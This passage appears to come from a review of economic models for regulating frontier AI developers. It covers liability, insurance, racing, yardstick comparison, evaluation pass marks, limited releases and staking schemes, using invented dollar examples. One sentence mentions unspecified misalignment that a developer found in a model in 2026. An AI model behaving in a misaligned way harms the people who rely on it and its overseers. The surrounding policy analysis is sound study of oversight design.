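*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured developers to take less care. An insurer can monitor the developer, make it bear part of each loss, refuse cover or fund safety research. But critics have documented insurers that encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information, or that underpriced risk to win customers. If premiums are low for every developer, they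 don't reward investment in safety.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than developers' customers, since customers put little pressure on developers to prevent them. He recommends requiring the major developers to insure against these risks through a single specialized insurer, ideally one that they own jointly. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned. He expects this would need government intervention and favors combining it with liability that does not depend on fault. The insurer would still have to estimate risks that developers understand better than it does, so insurance would shift the information problem to the insurer rather than solve it.

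Charging in full for harm is also not always best when someone else can react to the charge. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker, both looking for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank gets access to a powerful AI model first, which gives it time to repair flaws before the attacker can start. Liability for a breach determines how hard the bank works during that time.

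Greater liability makes the bank search harder for flaws, but an attacker who expects repairs will hurry. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents, so partial liability may be better than full liability. A longer head start makes higher liability more worthwhile, because the bank can do more of its work while the attacker has no access. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best, at least when few flaws are exposed to begin with. But delaying wider access harms other potential users of the model, which can justify both a shorter head start and weaker liability. Gans also finds that when AI gets better at finding flaws for both sides, staged access becomes worthwhile in more situations, but the best head start does not necessarily get longer.

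## Several developers: rivalry, racing and what one firm reveals about another

The case for waiting is strongest in an industry of very many small firms. D'Amato and Dijkstra studied such an industry in 2015 and found that the regulator reaches the first best by waiting but not by committing. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so this result applies only partly, and rivalry gives them motives that a single firm does not have.

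### Counting who invests

In the 2015 model, a new technology turns out to be either cheap or expensive to run, and the answer is the same for every firm. The firms know which it is, but the regulator doesn't. Firms differ only in the fixed cost of installing the technology. The regulator controls pollution with a tax or with tradable permits, and if it waits, events unfold as follows:

1. Each firm forms an expectation of the tax or permit price and works out what it would save by investing.
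2. It invests if the saving exceeds its own fixed cost. The saving is larger when the technology is cheap, so more firms invest in that case.
3. The regulator sees what share of firms has invested and infers whether the technology is cheap or expensive.
4. It sets the tax or the number of permits that suits that cost, which is what the firms had expected.

In one of D'Amato and Dijkstra's illustrations, 62.5 percent of firms invest if the technology is cheap and about 38 percent if it is expensive. No single firm can make a cheap technology look expensive, because about a quarter of the industry would have to hold back when it would otherwise invest.

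A regulator that commits has to choose one tax, or one number of permits, for both cases. With the same figures and equal odds, the outcomes are:

| Policy | Firms investing if cheap | Firms investing if expensive | Average extra social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax or permits set afterwards | 62.5% | 38% | None |
| Number of permits fixed first | 60% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Tax fixed first | 68% | 34% | 2.7% |

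If the technology turns out to be cheap, the fixed number of permits is too generous, so permits sell for little and too few firms invest. The fixed tax is too high, so too many firms invest. Both losses are small in this example, so waiting is only slightly better.

D'Amato and Dijkstra say that waiting works mainly because they assume each firm considers itself too small to affect policy. A small firm takes the expected price as given, and at that price its saving from investing matches the saving to society. With a few large firms, they expect waiting to miss the first best, and it might even be worse than committing.

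The result also depends on firms knowing the running cost before they invest, but an AI developer often learns how well a safety method works only after paying for it. It also requires the regulator to act as soon as it has counted, which D'Amato and Dijkstra themselves find hard to imagine. They call their waiting regulator a stylized benchmark.

### Five developers instead of one or thousands

A frontier developer is large enough to affect the rule, but it is not alone. How much difference do a few rivals make? The running example gives a rough answer. Suppose that every developer is high-cost and the regulator knows it. The regulator waits, sees how many developers have invested, and then sets one requirement for all of them that minimizes their average social cost. Each developer compares the fixed cost F with what it would save by investing:

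| Number of developers | Invests, if all the others do, when F is below | Invests, if none of the others do, when F is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| Very many | 0.078 | 0.050 |

The investment is worthwhile for society whenever F is below 0.0625. As before, a single developer almost never invests. But when there are five developers, one of them can lower the requirement only from 0.625 to 0.595 by holding back. If it expects the others to invest, it therefore invests in nearly every case where doing so is worthwhile for society.

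The right-hand column shows that with five developers and F at 0.05, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to invest. Each developer then pays 0.125, rather than the 0.167 it would pay if they all invested, so the developers would prefer this outcome even though it is worse for society. They might not need an explicit agreement to reach it, since each developer only has to expect the others not to invest.

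The last row shows that small firms can get stuck in the same way under a common requirement. D'Amato and Dijkstra's firms do not, because a tax or permit price falls as more firms invest, leaving the remaining firms with less reason to invest. A common requirement becomes stricter as more firms invest, so each investment gives the others more reason to follow. If the regulator instead commits to 0.625, every developer invests when F is below 0.078, whatever it expects the others to do.

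Real developers also differ in ways that only they can see. Their costs are partly shared, since they train similar models and read each other's published research, so a method that cuts the overhead of one company's classifiers will probably help others. But a developer with many customers in biology loses more business when its safeguards refuse questions about viruses. A regulator can therefore learn something about each developer's safety costs from the number that invest, though less than it would in the 2015 model.

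### Judging one developer by another

If developers' costs depend partly on common factors, a regulator can use one developer's results to check another's claims. Economists call this **yardstick comparison**. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes that the price a regulated firm receives should depend on the costs of identical firms. A firm that cuts its own costs then keeps the saving, because its price does not fall. Shleifer found that each firm makes the socially efficient effort to cut costs under this scheme. He noted that Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, pays hospitals in a similar way.

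An AI regulator could base each developer's requirement on what the *other* developers have achieved. A developer's own investment would then no longer make its requirement stricter, so it would behave like one of very many firms (see the table above). This works only if the regulator keeps its promise to ignore what it knows about a developer when setting that developer's requirement.

A more elaborate scheme does not need such a promise. In *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003) study a regulator that deals repeatedly with two firms whose costs tend to be similar. If a firm reports low costs, the regulator reimburses them. If it reports high costs, it receives a bonus when the other firm also reports high costs and pays a penalty when the other reports low costs.

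Suppose two developers have the same cost type 80 percent of the time. In the dollar example, a low-cost developer saves $30 million per model by passing as high-cost, or $120 million over four models. Let the bonus be $40 million and the penalty $160 million. A high-cost developer expects to break even, because it has an 80 percent chance of the bonus and a 20 percent chance of the penalty. A low-cost developer that lies faces the reverse odds, so it expects to lose $120 million, which cancels its gain from lying.

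Faure-Grimaud and Reiche prove that a scheme like this removes the ratchet effect, however long the relationship lasts and however weakly the developers' costs are related. But the bonus and penalty must grow as that relation weakens. If the two developers' costs matched only 60 percent of the time, the bonus would have to be $240 million and the penalty $360 million. A regulator might lack the power to impose such penalties, and paying large bonuses to AI companies for reporting high costs would be hard to defend in public.

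The scheme fails if the developers collude. If two low-cost developers both claim to be high-cost, each collects the bonus and gets the lenient treatment. Neither has a reason to tell the truth if it expects the other to lie. A regulator could not rule out collusion among five or six companies whose staff know one another and whose lawyers comment on the same draft rules.

Differences between firms also cause trouble when the regulator cannot see them, because they lead it to penalize honest developers. In the example with 80 percent odds, one truly high-cost developer in five pays $160 million because its rival's costs happen to be different. Shleifer's method can allow for differences that the regulator can observe. For example, a regulator can see that a developer that lets anyone download its model cannot run classifiers on other people's computers, and can avoid comparing it with a developer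 that keeps its model on its own servers.

The scheme also does little to encourage investment in safety. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche cite work by Dalen (1998) and Sobel (1999) on firms that can invest in lowering their costs before the regulator compares them. Unless the regulator commits beforehand, the comparison worsens hold-up because it lets the regulator take away everything the investment gained. Yardstick comparison can therefore help a regulator find out what safety costs today, but the regulator must also commit early if developers are to spend money on making safety cheaper.

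### Investing to make the rule stricter

A developer may also want a strict requirement, if its rivals would find it harder to meet. Puller builds this motive into a game with four steps:

1. The regulator announces a standard for the whole industry.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on reducing the cost of compliance.
3. The regulator looks at the results and changes the standard if it wants to.
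4. The firms compete for customers.

Puller's model has no private information, so every effect comes from the regulator's freedom to change the standard. A monopolist holds back on innovation, as in the models of a single firm. With several firms, an innovation can still lead to a stricter standard that raises the innovator's costs, but the standard raises rivals' costs too. Puller finds that a regulator who cannot commit to a standard may then get more innovation than one who can.

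In one of his examples, Whirlpool spent heavily on designing efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy standards. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool was using regulation to gain an advantage. In another, DuPont, a leading developer of substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation and hurt rivals that lacked good substitutes.

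This motive depends on how much more the rule would burden the rival. Puller notes that when two firms compete by choosing how much to sell, and demand follows a straight line, a firm's profit is proportional to

(a − 2c₁ + c₂)²

where c₁ is its own cost per unit, c₂ is its rival's, and a measures demand. Its own cost counts double, so a stricter standard helps it only if the rival's cost rises more than twice as much.

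In the dollar example, if both developers have invested, the strict level costs the low-cost developer an extra $30 million and its high-cost rival an extra $60 million. If their costs per unit rose in the same one-to-two ratio, the low-cost developer would break even. If the rival had not invested, it would face an extra $90 million, and the low-cost developer would gain.

But the regulator may not tighten the standard when the developer stands to gain. If both firms have invested, total social cost is $210 million at the strict level and $220 million at the moderate level, so the regulator tightens. If the rival has not invested, the figures are $245 million and $225 million, so the regulator keeps the moderate level. Puller acknowledges this possibility, though his main analysis assumes that innovation always leads to a stricter standard. He mentions that in 1998 the US Department of Energy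 worried about competition when it considered requiring every refrigerator to match the most efficient firm's.

The motive to burden rivals therefore gives a developer a reason not to hold back, but a regulator shouldn't count on it. The motive is strongest when one developer is somewhat ahead. It is weaker when the others are so far behind that a strict rule would drive them out of the market, or when they can copy the new method, since the rule would then burden them little.

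### Racing to be first

Developers compete on speed as well as cost. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

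If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race.

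Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe would cost each firm the equivalent of $1 trillion, and that its probability is 15 percent whoever wins. An 85 percent chance of the prize is worth $85 billion and the expected cost of catastrophe is $150 billion, so the winner expects to lose $65 billion. A firm that stays out while a rival wins expects to lose the full $150 billion. Every firm would therefore prefer that nobody raced, but each would rather win than have a rival win.

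Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more. A rule that restricts computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms, because firms with fewer resources might do less safety work as well as move more slowly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too.

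*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines the later decision to release a finished system. Each of two firms can release now or spend a period testing first. Testing never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. An early release reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

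Suppose that testing is perfect, so a firm learns nothing extra by releasing early. Serving the whole market earns $1 billion a period, an unsafe release costs $5 billion in liability, and each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases early and alone expects to lose $200 million in the first period. If both systems turn out to be safe, which happens 72 percent of the time when the risks are moderately correlated, it will later hold 70 percent of the market instead of 50. The extra share is worth an expected $144 million, which is less than the first-period loss, so the firm waits if it expects its rival to wait.

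If a firm expects its rival to release early, it does better by releasing early too. The two firms would split the early market, so its expected loss would be only $100 million. Waiting would leave it with 30 percent of the later market instead of 50, which again costs it $144 million. Both firms therefore release early and end up $100 million worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the first-mover share were 80 percent instead of 70, each firm would release early whatever it expected of the other.

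Firms can also be too slow to release. If testing is poor and the two systems are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from that whether the systems are safe. Choi and colleagues find that as the probability of an unsafe system rises, the outcome moves from a race to the bottom, to too few early releases, and then to both firms rightly waiting.

They show that liability can make the firms' joint interests match society's, but each firm may still release too early to get ahead of the other. They conclude that direct regulation of risky releases may be justified. In their model, a rule that made both firms test first would prevent the race only if it was in place before the first release. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm. This is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but may not hold for a model whose weights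 are already public or one that has enabled a serious attack.

### When a leading laboratory asks for rules

In these models, a leading developer has two self-interested reasons to support regulation. It may want to burden its rivals, as Maytag's executive said of Whirlpool, or it may want relief from a race that it dislikes but cannot leave on its own. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. The developer's leaders may also believe that the public needs protection.

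A regulator can learn something about a developer's motives from the details of what the developer asks for. A developer that wants to burden rivals will favor requirements that it already meets and they do not, and will keep its methods to itself. If it wants to escape a race instead, it has reason to accept requirements that it would also find hard to meet, and to help others comply. Anthropic published how it made its classifiers cheaper, which fits wanting to escape a race better than wanting to burden rivals, though rivals would still have to do the engineering.

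But a firm's market position can affect which rules it supports as much as its motives do. Puller describes how Chrysler favored a higher fuel economy standard in the 1980s because it had already given up much of its large-car business, while General Motors and Ford opposed the standard. A laboratory that sells mainly to businesses might sincerely support strict rules on consumer chatbots without having had to weigh the cost of complying. The leading developer may also welcome a rule that slows every developer equally, since that would preserve its lead.

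Anthropic has described a "race to the top" in which one developer makes safety a selling point and the others have to match it. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition produces some improvements, because companies hurry to fix unreliable models when customers get upset. A developer that expected competition to be enough would have little need for a legal requirement, so a developer's support for one suggests that it doubts customers will reward every kind of safety that matters.

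The regulator should be most careful about evidence that comes with the request. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of US health and safety standards, describes how companies obtain stricter standards on their own products by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. The information may be accurate but leave out what would help a rival. But a selfish motive does not make a proposed rule bad. Whirlpool stood to gain from tougher standards, and refrigerators that met them would still have used less electricity.

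### One requirement for everyone

A common requirement can help developers that would like to be safer but fear losing customers. For two low-cost developers in the dollar example, investing and meeting the strict level costs each $15 million more than not investing and meeting the moderate level. It also reduces expected harm by $50 million. Suppose $10 million of this saving goes to each developer, through fewer lawsuits and less damage to the industry's reputation.

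If both developers meet the strict level, each gains $20 million from reduced harm and pays $15 million, so each is $5 million better off. If only one does, it still pays $15 million but gains only $10 million from reduced harm, and its rival can undercut it. If it loses $25 million of business to the rival, it ends up $30 million worse off and the rival $35 million better off, so neither developer meets the strict level on its own. If the regulator fixes the strict level for both in advance, each can invest knowing that the other must bear the same cost.

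A requirement set later would also apply to both, but only from the day it took effect. By then, the careful developer would have moved researchers and computing power away from its next product, and the rival could have won customers who then stay. The careful developer also could not be sure that the eventual requirement would be strict, since a regulator who finds that few firms have prepared will be tempted to settle for less. An early requirement avoids this problem if it covers every serious competitor. If it leaves out a foreign company or a new entrant, the developers it covers could still lose customers to that firm.

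It also has to reach the right firms in the chain that leads from a general-purpose model to a finished product. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a general-purpose developer first brings a model up to some level of safety, and a specialist firm then adapts the model and can add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, that the firms split this equally, and that each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

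| Required level of safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist's product only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer's model, 1.2 for the specialist's product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the requirement is slightly below what the firms would have achieved without any rule, and it makes the product less safe. The developer knows that the specialist has to reach 0.9 by law, so it stops spending on safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a small profit.

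In the third row, requirements on both firms raise safety and both firms' profits. Without a rule, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. Each would do more if it could be sure the other would too, and the two requirements give them that assurance. Laufer and his co-authors describe such regulation as a commitment device for the firms, and it works because the firms know both required levels before either invests.

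Comparing the second and third rows shows that, in this model, a low requirement on the firms closest to consumers could lead the general-purpose developer to cut back on safety work. This matters for a regulator that is unsure what safety costs. It might start with such a requirement because it expects to do little harm and hopes to learn by observing that safety work.

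## Evaluation: fixing the pass mark before the evidence exists

A regulator will learn from developers' safety work mainly through their evaluations. Evaluation differs from a developer's other safety spending because it produces evidence that the regulator may use to demand more from the developer that pays for it. By contrast, a cheaper classifier saves the developer money whatever the regulator thinks of it.

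In the dollar example, the low-cost developer that has invested pays $20 million to meet the moderate level and $50 million to meet the strict one. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding a dangerous capability. If the regulator requires the moderate level until someone finds a danger, the test adds an expected $9 million to the developer's costs, on top of its price. If the regulator instead requires the strict level until the developer shows that the danger is absent, the test gives the developer a 70 percent chance of saving $30 million. The developer's interest in testing therefore depends on how the regulator treats an untested model, and the developer has to know this before it decides whether to test.

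Even under the first rule, testing is worthwhile for the developer if unknowingly releasing a dangerous model would cost it more than about $37 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and the strict level would prevent that loss. But much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

A developer that would rather not find problems can still produce a test report. It can test late, when the model already has customers and the regulator would hesitate to withdraw it. It can also test narrowly, for example by trying a few hundred simple requests for help with a weapon and leaving out long conversations, other languages and the software tools that customers will connect to the model. The report would be accurate but give little evidence of how dangerous the model is.

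Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to test, but the regulator must still decide how much proof is enough. The **pass mark** is the strength of evidence a developer must show before the regulator approves a system. The regulator can fix it before testing starts or set it as the results come in.

### When the applicant pays for the evidence

Henry and Ottaviani study this choice in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), with drug companies in mind. In their model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Test results arrive continuously, and everyone sees them and updates the estimated probability that the product is good. The company pays for the testing, profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, and can give up at any time. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. It pays nothing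 for the tests but loses something when a good product arrives late.

They compare three arrangements. In each of them the company decides when to give up, but the evidence needed for approval differs:

| Arrangement | How approval works | Pass mark | When the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant authority | The company chooses when to make a single request, and the regulator must accept or refuse for good | Lowest: approval just breaks even for the regulator | Latest |
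| No commitment | The regulator can always ask for more evidence | Highest | Earliest |
| Commitment | The regulator fixes the pass mark before testing starts | In between | In between |

Here the regulator commits to being more lenient than it would otherwise be, although people who call for firm rules often want strict ones. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an AI system has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Approving a safe system is worth $100 million to the public, and approving an unsafe one costs the public $200 million. Approval is worth $40 million to the developer whether or not the system is safe. Each test costs the developer $14 million, and the delay costs the public $10 million. A safe system always passes, and an unsafe one passes a quarter of the time.

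A system that has passed one test is 80 percent likely to be safe, so approving it is worth $40 million to the public. A second test would catch most of the remaining unsafe systems and raise the expected value to $70 million, or $60 million after subtracting the cost of the delay. A regulator that has not committed to a pass mark therefore asks for the second test. (A third test would not be worth the delay.) The developer foresees this. Its 53 percent chance of passing both tests is worth about $21 million, but it expects to spend about $23 million on testing, so it never starts. Because the regulator would not approve an untested system, no product is released.

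If the regulator commits to approving any system that passes one test, the developer runs the test because it expects to gain $11 million, and the public's expected gain is $15 million. The regulator would prefer two tests, but if it insisted on two, the developer would run none. Demanding a second test is another case of hold-up, because the regulator changes the terms after the developer has paid for the first result.

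The company in Henry and Ottaviani's model can test in very small steps, so a stricter pass mark makes it give up sooner instead of refusing to start. In their account, a regulator that lowers the mark slightly loses very little from approving a little earlier, because it was already close to its best choice. It gains much more from the extra testing, because a company with an easier target will continue through a run of bad results that would otherwise have made it quit. The regulator and the company are both better off than they would be without commitment.

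The regulator will be tempted to break this promise when the results are good. The best mark to commit to is higher for a product that looks more promising at the outset, so a regulator free to reset the mark after some good results would choose a stricter one than it had announced. A developer whose model did well in its first tests would then have to do even better in the next ones.

Henry and Ottaviani judge each arrangement by the sum of the company's and the regulator's gains, and the best one depends partly on how expensive testing is. If testing costs nothing and delay does no harm, commitment is ideal, and applicant authority lets through too many bad products. When testing is expensive enough, applicant authority gives the larger total. A regulator that ignores the company's costs and profits sets the pass mark too high even when it commits, so companies abandon too many good products.

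That conclusion carries over to frontier AI only if the regulator's estimate of the harm is roughly right. Under applicant authority, the developer stops testing as soon as the expected public benefit of approval equals the expected harm, which in the example is when the system is 67 percent likely to be safe. If an unsafe system would do more damage than the regulator thinks, approval at that point does more expected harm than good. Henry and Ottaviani also find that a regulator that does count the company's testing costs sometimes does best to commit to a stricter mark than it would otherwise apply, in order to discourage long trials of unpromising products.

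### A pass mark that depends on the results so far

A regulator can also commit to a pass mark that changes during testing. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, finds the best rule of this kind when, as before, the company pays for the tests and can quit. Under this rule, the mark stays fixed unless the results become so bad that the company is about to quit. The regulator then lowers the mark just enough to keep the company testing, and lowers it again each time the evidence reaches a new low. The regulator never raises the mark when results improve, and lets the company quit if the results become bad enough.

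If the regulator doesn't lower the pass mark after bad results, it gets no more evidence and no product. It is therefore better off lowering the mark and continuing, as long as the new mark is above its break-even point. As a result, approvals after long testing are more likely to be mistakes than quick approvals are.

Letting a company run a second trial after a failed one has much the same effect. Suppose a drug needs 10 points of favorable evidence to pass a trial and fails the first at minus 4. If the second trial also requires a gain of 10 points, the company can win approval with a total of 6. McClellan also points to Alzheimer's disease, where many drugs had failed and companies had become reluctant to invest. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed dropping one of its criteria for a successful trial.

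The best rule changes if the company already has private information about its product, for example from early laboratory work. The regulator would like to give promising products a lower pass mark, but every company would then claim to have one. McClellan finds that the regulator can solve this with a fast track that carries a penalty. A company that reports a promising product gets a low pass mark, but if the results fall to a set level, the mark jumps up. It can come down later if the evidence gets worse.

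The penalty deters false claims because a company with a doubtful product is more likely to suffer it. Suppose the fast track saves a developer $5 million in testing, and falling off it costs $20 million. A developer with good internal results might see a 10 percent chance of falling off and expect to gain $3 million from the fast track. One with worrying results might see a 50 percent chance and expect to lose $5 million. Each developer's choice therefore reveals what it knows, and the regulator does not need to pay or charge anyone. The FDA's fast-track programs, which began in 1988, similarly allow the agency to remove a drug when its trials disappoint.

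Commitment matters much more in this second case. When the company has no private information, McClellan shows that the regulator can get the same result without a binding promise. That seems to conflict with Henry and Ottaviani, probably because the players in their uncommitted case respond only to the current evidence, while McClellan's can also respond to what happened before. When the company does have private information, the regulator has to commit. Once a developer has fallen off the fast track, the higher mark hurts both the developer and the regulator, so the regulator would like to cancel the penalty. If developers expected that, doubtful applicants would choose the fast track too.

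McClellan also finds that the regulator does better when only the company knows for certain whether its product is good than when both are equally ignorant, because a company with a bad product gives up sooner. Making companies pay more for testing can also help the regulator, since it discourages those with doubtful products.

Applying these rules to AI raises two difficulties. If an unsafe system would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good, approval does more good than harm on average only when the probability of safety exceeds 99 percent. The regulator then has almost no room to lower the pass mark, however discouraged the developer becomes. AI developers can also change a system between tests, whereas product quality is fixed in the theoretical models behind these rules. A developer that fails a test can retrain the system and try again, and the earlier results may be weak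 evidence about the new version.

Both models also assume that the regulator sees every result. McClellan justifies this for drugs by noting that regulators can make companies register trials in advance. Henry and Ottaviani add that a company could keep its results private until it chose to disclose them, as long as they were verifiable and the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. Without some record of the attempts, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety. In the example above, an unsafe system has a 25 percent chance of passing one test. If its developer can secretly run four independent tests and report the best result, that chance rises to 68 percent. A reported pass then implies only a 59 percent chance that the system is safe, which is below the regulator's break-even point. The regulator would have to refuse even a developer that had run only one test, because it could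 not distinguish that developer from one that had run four.

### When developers sincerely think the risk is small

Some developers may skip tests because they believe their systems are harmless, without intending to hide anything. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator and a developer that disagree about the risk. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, but the regulator does not know how optimistic the developer is. In the first of two periods, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer can release the system or withdraw it.

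Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people would each gain $100 a year from using a system. The regulator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it does $400 of harm to the rest of society for each user, and otherwise none. The regulator's expected harm is therefore $160 per user, more than the $100 gain, so immediate release looks like a bad idea. The developer puts the chance at only 10 percent, which makes the expected harm $40.

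A charge for realized harm would not stop this developer. It can sell the system for $100 and expects to pay $40 in charges, so it releases the system to everyone, even though the regulator expects society to lose $60 per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a charge works perfectly when the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs. It fails here because the developer underestimates the charges it will pay.

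The regulator could instead charge the developer $160 per user, the harm that the regulator itself expects. The developer would then no longer release the system to everyone just to make money in the first period, but it might still run too large a test. The developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the test will show the system to be harmless and allow a profitable release, while the regulator puts that chance at 60 percent. The developer therefore values the information more and is willing to expose more people to get it.

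The regulator could adjust the charge to correct for the developer's optimism, but it would have to know how optimistic the developer was. If it asked, the developer would exaggerate its worry to pay less. A single charge for all developers would be too low for the most optimistic and too high for others.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule solves the problem:

1. The regulator either allows full release or limits the developer to a test with a set number of users.
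2. After seeing what the test reveals, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

In the example, suppose a test with 100,000 users is enough to settle the question. The test has an expected cost to society of $6 million. The regulator then has a 60 percent chance of being able to approve a release worth $1 billion in the following year, so the rule has an expected value of $594 million. Releasing the system to everyone immediately would lose an expected $600 million in the first year, which would cancel the expected gain from the second.

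The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because in this model every developer wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator would choose. Each one therefore tests on as many people as the limit allows. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a sufficiently elaborate charge could achieve the same result, for example by confiscating the developer's revenue if it chose the wrong number of users, but this is in effect a limit enforced by a fine.

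The rule also works without commitment. The regulator makes its second decision after seeing the results, and the developer has no reason to avoid producing them. This result favors waiting much more than Henry and Ottaviani's does, because the set-up differs in two ways. The developer earns money from the people who take part in the test, so testing is worthwhile for it even without a promise. It also cannot make its system safer, so it has no safety investment to cut back.

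### Withdrawal and what a small test can reveal

If the developer cannot withdraw the system after releasing it, the second stage is useless. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as a special case. The regulator then allows release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbids it otherwise. In the example, it would have to forbid a system it thinks is 60 percent likely to be harmless.

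Withdrawal is realistic for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, at least before customers come to depend on it. It is no longer realistic once anyone has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A regulator could still require a period of hosted access before the developer published the weights, but this would not show what people could do by modifying the model, which is a large part of the added risk of publication.

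The test also has to be informative about the harm that matters. A limited release would probably show whether a chatbot gave bad financial advice, but it would be much less useful for detecting rare disasters. If a model would contribute to a catastrophe once in every 10 million user-years, a one-year test with 100,000 users would have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the danger. If the developer selected those users for their good character, it would learn even less about deliberate misuse. Expert attackers could search for harmful uses directly, but Guerreiro and colleagues leave such testing out of their analysis for simplicity.

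Longer experience may also contradict a short test. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by assuming that early harm is only a noisy guide to later harm and that testing leaves some uncertainty. Anthropic's surprise at the severity of the misalignment it found in the summer of 2026 suggests that this uncertainty can be large.

One response is to keep learning after approval. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model a phase of costly testing before a product's introduction, followed by a phase in which people learn from its use, possibly at a different speed. Enough bad news in the second phase leads to withdrawal. This makes early approval less risky, but it relies on the first bad news being limited enough to leave time to act, and a catastrophic risk might give no clear sign before the catastrophe happens.

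Guerreiro and colleagues also use the regulator's beliefs to measure what is best for society. If the developer is more optimistic because it knows more, a limit based on the regulator's beliefs may needlessly keep a useful system from people. They accept that charges on realized harm work well when developers are much better informed than the regulator and the two disagree only slightly.

The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, as a real case of a limited release. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. The case shows that a developer will sometimes choose such a test voluntarily. In the paper's model, this happens when the developer would suffer enough of the harm itself. Even then, the developer would choose a larger test than the regulator would, and it would withdraw the system in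 fewer cases.

### Making developers bet on their own tests

A regulator can also ask developers to risk money on their test results. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a developer pays an entry fee and takes a statistical test whose result determines how much its license to sell is worth. The regulator sets the fee and the test so that a developer that does not comply cannot expect to recover the fee.

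Suppose the fee is $15 million and a full license is worth $250 million. The regulator needs a test that a non-compliant developer has at most a 6 percent chance of passing. Since 6 percent of $250 million is $15 million, such a developer gains nothing on average by applying. A compliant developer with an 80 percent chance of passing gets an average of $200 million from applying, before the fee, so it will pay. The regulator does not have to know which kind of developer it faces, because each developer can decide for itself whether applying is worth the fee.

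In another version, the stake grows or shrinks with each test question. Suppose the rules require a model to handle more than 90 percent of dangerous requests safely. The developer starts with its $15 million fee. Each safe answer multiplies the stake by 1.1, and each unsafe one multiplies it by 0.1. This is a fair bet for a model that answers safely exactly 90 percent of the time, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Thirty safe answers in a row would raise the stake above $250 million, where the regulator caps it. A model that answers safely 99 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance of such a run, and one that does so 90 percent of the time has a 4 percent chance. A single unsafe answer among the 30 would leave a license worth about $24 million.

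The developer can also choose a more cautious bet, such as one that multiplies the stake by 1.05 for a safe answer and by 0.55 for an unsafe one. A developer confident in its model will choose the bolder bet.

Staking deals better with sincere overconfidence than a charge on harm does. An overoptimistic developer facing a charge releases its system and discovers its mistake when the harm occurs. If it has to take a test first, its optimism makes it more likely to apply but no more likely to pass, so it will probably lose its fee and never get a full license.

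The fee has to be large enough, relative to the value of the license, to deter developers from gambling on the test. If a license for a frontier model were worth $50 billion and the fee were still $15 million, a non-compliant model's 6 percent chance of passing would be worth $3 billion, and every developer would gamble. The regulator would have to raise the fee to $3 billion or use a test that a non-compliant model passes no more than 0.03 percent of the time. A fee that high would exclude safe developers that could not raise the money, and a test that strict would need many more questions and might fail some safe models.

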